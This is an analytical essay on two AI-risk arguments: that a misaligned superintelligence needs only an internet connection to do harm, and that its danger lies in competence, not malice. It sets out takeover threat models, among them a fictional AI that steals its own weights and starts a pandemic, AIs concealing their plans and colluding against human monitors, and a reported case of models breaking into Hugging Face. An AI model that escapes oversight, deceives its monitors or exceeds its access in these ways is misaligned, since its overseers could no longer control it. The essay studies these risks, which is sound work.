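# Why a superintelligence would need only an internet connection, and why AI risk arguments stress competence over malevolence

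## What do the two claims say, and whom were they answering?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often rely on two claims about a misaligned superintelligence. This is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, with goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The internet claim is that such a system would not need a body to do great harm, because an internet connection would be enough. The competence claim is that the danger comes from the system's skill at reaching its goals, and that it need not hate anybody.

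The two claims appear a few lines apart in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's list of his posts dates the page to 7 August 2016, but someone has added to it since, because it now recommends talks from a 2017 conference. Tegmark writes that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence", and that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". He says the connection "may enable" it to beat the financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons beyond human understanding. The slogan that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection leaves out this "may", which makes it a good deal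 stronger than Tegmark's sentence. He adds that even if nobody could build robots, a very clever and very rich system could pay or manipulate people into working for it without their knowing.

Here, a system has a goal if its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it feels or wants anything. Tegmark's example is a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of its flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and someone it was chasing would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. Misalignment is a gap between the goal a system has and the one people meant it to have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives the example of an order to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs. A system could do this by closing every bridge from 5 to 10 in the morning, which would defeat the purpose of having roads. Malevolence is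 much narrower than misalignment, because it means treating harm to others as an end in itself rather than as a side effect or a means.

People do not agree that any current AI system is a superintelligence, but as of October 2026 the strongest systems solve research-level math problems and do software work that would take a skilled person many hours. Many already run as agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, and those tools connect them to the internet.

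### Where the wording came from

The list of feats is older than the page. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) had published it on 1 May in an Independent article whose headline asks whether people are taking AI seriously enough. The article was by the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Tegmark himself. Prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, they complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. The article lists markets, inventions, leaders and incomprehensible weapons in the same order as the page and in nearly the same words. It doesn't mention the internet connection or contrast malevolence with competence. Its point was that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can.

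The claim about an internet connection appears in a Future of Life Institute FAQ dated 12 October 2015. In response to a question about how AI could cause harm if it cannot handle anything physical, the institute says that the new and risky part is the ability to build intelligence, and that hinges and motors are not new. It adds that a human-level AI with "merely an internet connection" could make money on financial markets, invent things, hack computers, and manipulate or pay people.

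The 2015 claim is about a "human-level" system, one no cleverer than people, and everything on its list is something that some people already do for a living from a desk. The 2016 claim is about a superhuman system and adds weapons to the list. The earlier claim is bolder in that it assumes less intelligence, but more modest about what the system could do. It is also much easier to check against existing systems.

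The competence claim appeared on the institute's site the same October day, when Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reproduced Hawking's answers to questions from Reddit users. The first question came from a teacher of AI whose classes kept ending up in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that the media exaggerate the danger. In the teacher's view, software has no motives, sentience or evil morality and only optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. The thing to fear is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, as with any complex code.

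Hawking agreed with the teacher about the media but was not reassured. He replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would suffer if those goals differed from what they want. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has no hatred of ants but floods an anthill because it is in the area. Both the teacher and Hawking assumed that the machine would bear no grudge. The teacher took this as a reason to calm down, while Hawking thought it was irrelevant because a machine could harm people without malice.

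The analogy shows that indifference can kill, but it assumes that an AI system would have as much power over people as people have over ants. Whether it would depends on how much power intelligence brings. The analogy also assumes that the builder has no reason to care about ants. A system that people have trained at length to care about people may be different.

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the analogy of the ant-hater and the dam almost word for word. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board and had written the 2014 article with Tegmark. Both versions come from a small circle of people sharing a text, so the repetition adds no independent support.

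### The robot on the front page

The circle wanted to correct headlines, among other things. On the Future of Life Institute page, Tegmark quotes one, "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", and says such articles usually come with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He says they combine three misconceptions in one scenario: that the worry is about consciousness, about evil, and about robots.

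Tegmark had received this treatment himself. Scientific American ran excerpts from an interview with him as *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, under a picture of a robot arm. Muehlhauser's (2014) *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, an attempt to clear up some confusions for the World Economic Forum, carried a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand working a switchboard. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking*, a digest of the Reddit session, shortened the teacher's long and careful question to "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?" The blog post *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) described warnings about robots taking over the world as periodically convulsing the media. The trigger that December was Hawking's remark to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His stated reason, which involved neither robots nor malice, was that AI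 would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back.

The other target was an expert, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub reposted from the site of his later company, Rethink Robotics, he told everyone to relax. He argued that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI" in the next few hundred years, because people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the enormous task of building a being with intentions. Deep learning, the technique behind that progress, could pick out pictures of cats without any grasp of what a cat is, and it gave a machine no goals or "wants". Even the Roomba, perhaps the most wilful robot then on the market, didn't know that humans exist and treated them like any other obstacle.

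Brooks then wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, a deep enough understanding of humans to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools" with which to out-manipulate them. He thought each of these was most likely centuries away. He was therefore denying both the motive and the means, and the two claims on Tegmark's page, that a dangerous AI needs neither ill will nor hands, match the two parts of that denial. Tegmark says there that he sympathises with Brooks and other robotics pioneers who feel demonised by the tabloids. Brooks's phrase "and/or other tools" does, however, leave room for a machine that works entirely through a network.

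Brooks's essay relies mostly on its timetable, which neither claim addresses. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI to show that "no one knows, they just guess". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) relays a reply from Kaj Sotala, one of the analysis's two authors, that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, then nobody knows that it is centuries off either. The piece comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

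### Russell's answer, and three sceptics

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook of AI, took up the argument on Edge, an online forum for scientists and other intellectuals. His piece, "Of Myths and Moonshine", takes its title from the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell remarked that the gap between an authority's "impossible" and the idea that proves him wrong may be a matter of hours, whereas Brooks had talked of centuries. One anecdote can't show that AI was close, and Russell didn't claim it did. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), published by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reports that he asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility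 is more than infinitesimal.

Russell states the competence claim more exactly in a passage that MIRI quotes at length. The concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The quality of a decision here means the score it can be expected to bring under a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes that a designer gives the system. Nothing in that definition requires the score to track what people care about, and a system can push whatever the score leaves out to harmful extremes. Russell's second problem is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help with the assigned task.

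He also made an early form of the internet claim, a year before the FAQ. He wrote that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity, especially if it was connected through the internet to the world's information, billions of screens and most of our infrastructure.

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection based on consciousness in his review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that set off much of this debate. Searle argued that the danger from a maliciously motivated machine is real only if the malice is real, and that computers can't have real malice because they aren't conscious. The argument may well be sound against anyone who fears malice, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who, as MIRI points out, defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. He is concerned with a system that gets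 better and better at planning and scientific prediction until its plans treat humans as resources or competition. Such a system could be dangerous without having beliefs or desires, just as a missile is.

Russell's piece was one of many responses to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who challenges the internet claim more directly than Brooks does. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) asks his audience to imagine a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them. In the other, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thinks the difference doesn't matter, because the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, causes the problem in both cases. He argues that talk of autonomous algorithms distracts from the hard political job of keeping dangerous actuators out of circulation.

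Lanier is right that something physical has to do the damage. The internet claim is, in effect, that the actuators already exist, as machinery with a network connection and people who will act for money or because they have been fooled. If so, his remedy covers only part of the problem, because a government can restrict drones but can hardly restrict the supply of people who could be paid to act. The dispute is about how much a system could do through ordinary people and equipment, which is partly a question of fact.

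Another sceptic, Michael Littman of Brown University, doubted the premise that a superintelligence would exist. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that he called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against the limits of growing computer power and against NP-completeness, a property of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The two claims do not address his objection, because they concern what would follow if such a system existed.

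### Means and motive

The internet claim is about how a superintelligence could cause harm, while the competence claim is about why it might. Either could be true without the other, but they are usually made together, so it is easy to treat support for one as support for both.

Either claim could be true while the other is false. If training went wrong and a superintelligence came to value human suffering for its own sake, and it could act on that through a network, the internet claim would be true but the danger would come from malevolence. If a superintelligence had no interest in people, but every important machine needed a human operator and people refused its money and saw through its lies, the internet claim would be false. Its skill would still become dangerous once somebody gave it factories or robots. Testing whether a model can break into a computer therefore provides evidence about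 means, but almost none about motive. Investigating why a model did something harmful provides evidence about motive, even if the harm was trivial.

The competence claim is also only about the machine's motives, and it doesn't rule out danger from human malice. The Future of Life Institute lists two ways in which AI is most likely to become dangerous. The first is a weapon that people have programmed to kill, in the hands of the wrong person. The second is a system that finds a destructive route to a beneficial goal.

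### Enough for what?

Tegmark writes that a superintelligence could "cause us trouble" over the internet, which is a weak claim. But a few lines later he discusses whether humans might cede control of the planet. The internet claim has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and people switch between them.

The mildest version of the internet claim is that a connection is enough to cause serious harm, such as deaths or losses in the billions from an attack on hospitals or a power grid. Human criminals and governments already do grave damage over networks, so such harm hardly requires a superintelligence.

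A much stronger version is that an internet connection is enough for takeover, meaning a lasting loss of human control over the world to AI systems, with or without human extinction. People would notice, cut cables, shut down data centres and call in the army, so for the loss of control to last, the system would have to prevent all of that or survive it.

Extinction requires killing everyone, including people who live far from any network. That takes something physical, such as a pathogen, and somebody or something has to make it. A system with goals beyond that day would also need machinery that runs without people. Extinction differs from takeover in more than the number of deaths, because a system without such goals could conceivably kill everyone and then stop when the power failed, leaving nobody in control.

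Evidence for a weaker version of the claim doesn't support a stronger version equally well. A model that breaks into a company's servers is good evidence that software can do serious harm, but it only slightly strengthens the case that software could take over, because the company's engineers can still shut it down.

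## Does enough intelligence, with a connection, amount to power?

The idea that software could take over the world through a network starts from an observation about people. A chief executive can close a factory on another continent without leaving her desk, and a general rarely fires a gun. As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People exercise much of their power through messages, money and software, and not with their own hands.
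2. A system with an internet connection can send messages, move money and run software, so it can do whatever a person working remotely can do.
3. A superintelligence would do these things better than people, much faster, and in many copies at once.
4. Therefore a misaligned superintelligence with a connection could become more powerful than everyone who opposed it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison to show how much force a person can exert through messages. The example comes from *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It is a good example, but the bosses had loyal gangs and frightening reputations before they went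 to prison, and a newly built AI system would have neither.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that can use the internet directly can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. It would have the same access, but it would also need the skill to use it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, which was about as much as METR's tasks could measure. Completing two days' work half the time is impressive, but an employer expects a remote worker to keep projects going for months. A superintelligence would, by definition, be able to do that.

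By definition, a superintelligence would do better than any one person. That doesn't mean it would do better than all people together, who start out with the armies, the power stations and the legal title to nearly everything. Similarly, a chess champion might beat anyone in a crowd but be unable to keep the crowd out of the room. The best-known versions of the argument address this gap in different ways.

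### Three versions of the argument

Bostrom's version is in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, where he describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group in 2014, lists them:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
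- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on all this

Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This closes the gap between outdoing each person and outdoing everyone, but only by stipulation. A system that could out-hack and out-plan all of humanity together would be hard to stop, but Bostrom still needs an argument that any system would get that far. Here he relies on one skill producing the others. A system that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. In his scenario, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of the improving. It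 then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't resist.

There is now some evidence about the first part of this. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's own contribution to the research probably accounting for most of the speed-up. So Bostrom's mechanism seems to work in a weak form, with people still directing it. But METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. One company doubling its pace is also much less than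 one system outdoing all the world's other researchers. Outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration could continue, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

Bostrom's chapter also describes a much lower threshold for an agent with no opponents. He thinks that such an agent, if patient and well coordinated, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more intelligence than humans already have. On this view, an AI needs the superpowers mainly because it would have opponents. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes in its premise both the "cognitive and physical means" to bring the earth's resources under control. An internet connection would have to supply the physical means.

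Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on a list of abilities than on the size of the gap between a superintelligence and people. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for the legal and security site Lawfare. The switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes, hold far more in memory, and find strategies in areas of science that people haven't reached. They compare a contest between people and such a machine to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army.

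The comparison shows well how lopsided a fight can be, but the cavalry officers of 1825 were presumably no less intelligent than officers today. They would lose because they lacked two centuries of inventions and the factories to make them. So the comparison holds only if a superintelligence could do a similar amount of inventing and building before anybody stopped it.

Holden Karnofsky makes a version of the argument that needs only AI systems with roughly human abilities. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes these systems can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later posts. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down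 our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and that a population of AI systems without bodies is no different.

### How large a population?

Karnofsky gets the size of his population from how much more computation it takes to train an AI system than to run it. Training takes an enormous amount, but each copy of the trained system needs only a tiny fraction of that to work, so the owner can use the same computers to run many copies.

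Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is a little over 300 million years, or enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. He rounds this to "several hundred million" copies, which is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He regards this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

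This is an estimate from 2022 about a system that nobody had built. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with biological brains, and he picked values to suit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate instead, with the same figure for training, would reduce the 300 million copies to about 30 million. He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would raise the number, since training would then take far more computation. The exact figure matters less than the ratio behind it. As long as training takes vastly more computation than running, whoever has enough computing power to train one such system can run a great many.

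Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Karnofsky's estimate is about 10,000 times larger, but it measures something different. He calculated how many copies the training computers could run if their owner used them for nothing else, whereas Anthropic counted only the agents it chose to run on one platform, which excludes everything its customers run. The agents' abilities also differ from those of Karnofsky's copies, since Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, does not work with full autonomy in any area of research the company measured. The count therefore can't confirm or refute the estimate, but it shows that a company will run tens of thousands of agents at once before they can fully replace a remote worker.

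A large population of AIs matters only if it acts together, and Karnofsky assumes that it does. Three hundred million copies doing the accounts of rival firms are a labour force, but they would become something like an army if they shared a goal and could communicate about it, all without their owners noticing.

People might also decide not to create so many copies. Karnofsky thinks this would leave a different danger, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". There would be plenty of computing power for rent and hardly any AI systems competing for it. A single system that broke into enough servers to copy itself could find some human allies, make money and multiply. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. This scenario requires much less coordination between systems, but it depends much more on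 one system getting away unnoticed.

### Intelligence without power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the step from intelligence to power in his review of Bostrom's book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their spectacular power over nature. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice, but Davis asked what would follow if it compared more as an elephant does to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice and have not taken over anything. He thought Bostrom had slipped into treating great intelligence as "virtual omnipotence".

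MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) answers that a system can be far from omnipotent and still win. Humans can't do everything they want, but their advantage over chimpanzees is decisive. MIRI also argues that the differences between animal brains are a poor guide to the differences between brains and computers. Bostrom thought that a speed-up of at least a million times over the human brain was physically possible. Scientists who thought a million times faster would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day. Davis had remarked that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine eventually reaches the same result. That is true of a mathematical proof, but in a conflict the faster side can act first and prevent the slower one from succeeding.

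MIRI also points out that if "intelligence" means whatever ability lets an agent solve practical problems and shape the future in many environments, then more intelligence trivially brings more power. This helps explain why the debate makes little progress. Defenders of the internet claim tend to use the word this way, while Davis and other critics mean something closer to cleverness, which doesn't guarantee power. The broader definition can't settle whether a real system that is superb at mathematics and programming would also be superb at getting its way in the world.

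MIRI grants that thinking speed might not always be what limits a system. If a breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, building it could take longer than the thinking, and people could more easily monitor and regulate the project. Kevin Kelly (2017) made this his main objection to claims of runaway progress in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired. He uses the name "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no amount of reading would tell anyone how the human body works. Experiments on living things can go no faster than the biological processes they study. Simulations can run faster than reality, he says, but only because they leave something out.

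Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do. Kraus reports that they expect it to extract more from existing data, design its technology with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed things up a great deal, but doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than humans. Laboratory delays could therefore still matter a lot for any plan that needs a new weapon. They matter much less for breaking into computers, trading or persuading people, where a system finds out quickly whether something worked. Kelly's objection counts mostly against technology research among Bostrom's six superpowers.

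Kelly also denied that "smarter than humans" means anything, because intelligence has many dimensions and no creature leads in all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns. Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". I think he is right, because a system that leads in enough of the dimensions that matter in a contest can be dangerous without leading in all of them.

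Even with all the money and labour that Karnofsky describes, an AI might be stopped when it tried to use them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this more practical objection in the comments under his own article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Suppose an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers, and wants an army of robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world it needs a permit to build a large factory, and the local authorities will want to meet the CEO. The people it hires will work out what they are making, and some of them will tell the government. If it moves to an uninhabited Pacific island, it has to build the port and the airport first, and somebody will notice the deliveries. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't, but he expects that anyone trying to build a top-tier military would "get noticed and stopped"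 long before becoming a global threat.

One reader answered that an AI could take over systems whose instructions people already follow. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack items as software directs, so they might not know that an AI controlling the software was sending drones to someone it had fooled. Lee found the example interesting but had trouble seeing how swarms of consumer drones would lead to world takeover. That objection seems right, and it points to the same gap as before between serious harm and takeover.

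Lee does agree with Karnofsky that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would therefore keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Davis likewise wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and the nuclear weapons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also separate intelligence from power in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", and want people to limit the power that AI systems get. Karnofsky expects people to give AI more power by default, because companies and armies will benefit from handing work over to it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much restraint people will show.

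### What the tiger analogy leaves out

Tegmark's myths page argues that intelligence enables control, since people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Bostrom's version is more careful. As a reader paraphrases it in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, slightly better mental faculties let humans pass on culture better than other species, which made humans successful, and much greater intelligence would therefore bring extreme power.

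The reader then points out that the conclusion doesn't follow from the explanation. If humans succeeded because they pass on knowledge so well, then better ways of passing on knowledge bring power, and general intelligence may not be the key. An unarmed person in a cage with a tiger is in serious trouble, however clever she is. People control tigers with large numbers of other people and with rifles and fences, which took many generations to develop. A commenter on Lee's article makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans were no smarter than the people they conquered, but they brought diseases and guns, and without their tools they would have needed decades to make a gun.

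Intelligence accounts for some of humanity's power. Another member of the reading group observes that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But humans 20,000 years ago had little of the power that people have today, and brains haven't changed nearly enough since to explain the difference.

Even if human power comes from culture and numbers, AI could still be dangerous. Developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so a system would not have to rediscover skills such as metalworking. Copies of a system can also share what they learn far faster than people can teach one another. The reader who raised the objection said the improvements that would matter are more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval, and granted that AI may well have them. The objection therefore weakens the picture of a lone genius overpowering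 the world, but it is much less of a problem for Karnofsky's picture of a large, well-connected population.

The comparison with tigers has another weakness, which this reply doesn't address. Unlike tigers, humans have culture, allies and an awareness that they are in a contest. They also build the AI systems, choose what to train them on and can test them before release. Even if a system came to know more than people do, it would have started with knowledge that people already had.

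### Would other AI systems defend us?

A superintelligence might also have to deal with other AI systems. Kraus suggests that by the time one exists, there could be billions of highly competent agents, and many of them might work to stop any single agent from taking over. Cheap, fast language models could also read a more capable system's memory, outputs and emails for signs that it was plotting.

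A simple version of this already exists. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the agents in Anthropic's count before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these reach a human, so software does nearly all of the monitoring. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions both systems missed, and a superintelligence would be much harder to monitor than today's agents.

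Yudkowsky and Soares think AI defenders would be no help. If nobody knows how to steer AI systems reliably, nobody can steer the defenders either, and they could make a deal with the attacker that excludes people. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about the hope for a balance of power between companies and governments that all have AI. He argues that if the AI systems have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total strength against that of humans, regardless of who nominally owns them.

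But this assumes that the defenders would go wrong together. That could happen, especially if every company trained its systems in similar ways and made the same mistakes. If the mistakes differed, one system's strange goals would give another little reason to help it, although the two might still bargain at our expense. Kraus adds that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. A defending system with some odd preferences can still raise the alarm. The strength of this defence depends on how similar the failures of different AI systems would be, which is an open question.

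### Five steps, and more than one try

Some sceptics object that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of conditions, and that if any one of them failed, the catastrophe would not happen. A column in Scientific American makes this argument, quoting a list of conditions that the engineer Alan Winfield drew up in 2014. His list concerns building a superintelligence, but the reasoning applies equally to what the superintelligence would have to do next.

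Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable that gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody is monitoring, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Nobody knows the real chances, and 50% just makes the arithmetic easy.

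That assumes one try at each step. If the system gets three independent tries, it fails at a step only when all three fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. Each step then succeeds 87.5% of the time, and all five succeed 51% of the time. So the same plan goes from very unlikely to slightly better than even, with no change in how hard any single attempt is. Other assumptions give results in between:

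| Assumption | Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 3% |
| Three attempts that succeed or fail together | 50% | 3% |
| Three attempts, with a 50% risk after each failure that defenders end the whole plan | 66% | 12% |
| Three attempts, with each failure halving the chance of the next | 67% | 14% |
| Three independent attempts | 87.5% | 51% |

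Attempts often aren't independent, because they can fail for the same reason. If a laboratory refuses every order from a customer it hasn't met, a second order will fail just as the first did. But a system could also learn from a failure, which would raise its chances on the next attempt, so dependence doesn't always favour the defenders.

The steps may also not be independent, which is a problem for the sceptics' calculation. A system that can steal its own weights past a competent security team is probably good at other difficult things too. In the extreme case, half of all possible systems could manage every step and the other half none. The chance of passing all five would then be 50%, even with a single try at each. Multiplying the separate chances, as the 3% figure does, gives much too low an answer whenever the same ability decides several steps.

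There could also be more than one system. If each had an independent 3% chance of getting through the whole chain, it would take 23 of them to make at least one success more likely than not. But defenders would probably respond to failed attempts by fixing security holes, tightening access to laboratories or switching the system off, which would make later attempts harder.

For that to happen, the defenders have to notice the failure and understand what caused it. In the story of Sable, intelligence agencies detect the cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI has become so capable. A competent system would try not to fail in public. Karnofsky compares it to a population planning a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits until it has a real chance of winning. He expects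 some warning signs but doubts they would be enough for people to stop a takeover in time.

One recent warning did produce a response. Ghaffary mentions in a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), that OpenAI paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. OpenAI noticed the hack, correctly blamed its own models and changed what it was doing. The story of Sable includes none of these steps. But OpenAI found out only after the models had broken in, and it paused only some of the training.

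## What harm can a system do through software alone?

Attacking computers is the most direct way for a system without a body to cause harm. An agent with a connection can act just by issuing commands, without anyone having to build a device or make a chemical first, and it usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked. Hospitals keep prescriptions and test results on computers, banks hold most of their money as database entries, and power companies open and close switches over networks. If even the mildest version of the internet claim is true, computer attacks should provide the first evidence. By October 2026 there was evidence from simulated attacks and from several real ones.

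### A simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

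A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for both models, with a newer version of Mythos Preview finishing in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously finished Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

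A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so ten attempts are too few to establish which company's model is the better attacker. The results do show that two models can sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish, which no model had managed before April.

The trend is clearer in AISI's shorter tasks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how much further their abilities go.

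The ranges are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to get first. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. When AISI later compared models that anyone can download, it still listed the same gaps. The results also understate what the models can do in one respect, because their performance was still improving when they reached AISI's limit on computation.

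Defenders can use the same skill. In weekly sessions, UK Government teams have used frontier models to search public government code for flaws to fix. The government warns that a high score in a synthetic test doesn't necessarily carry over to real vulnerabilities. A much more realistic test took place by accident in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

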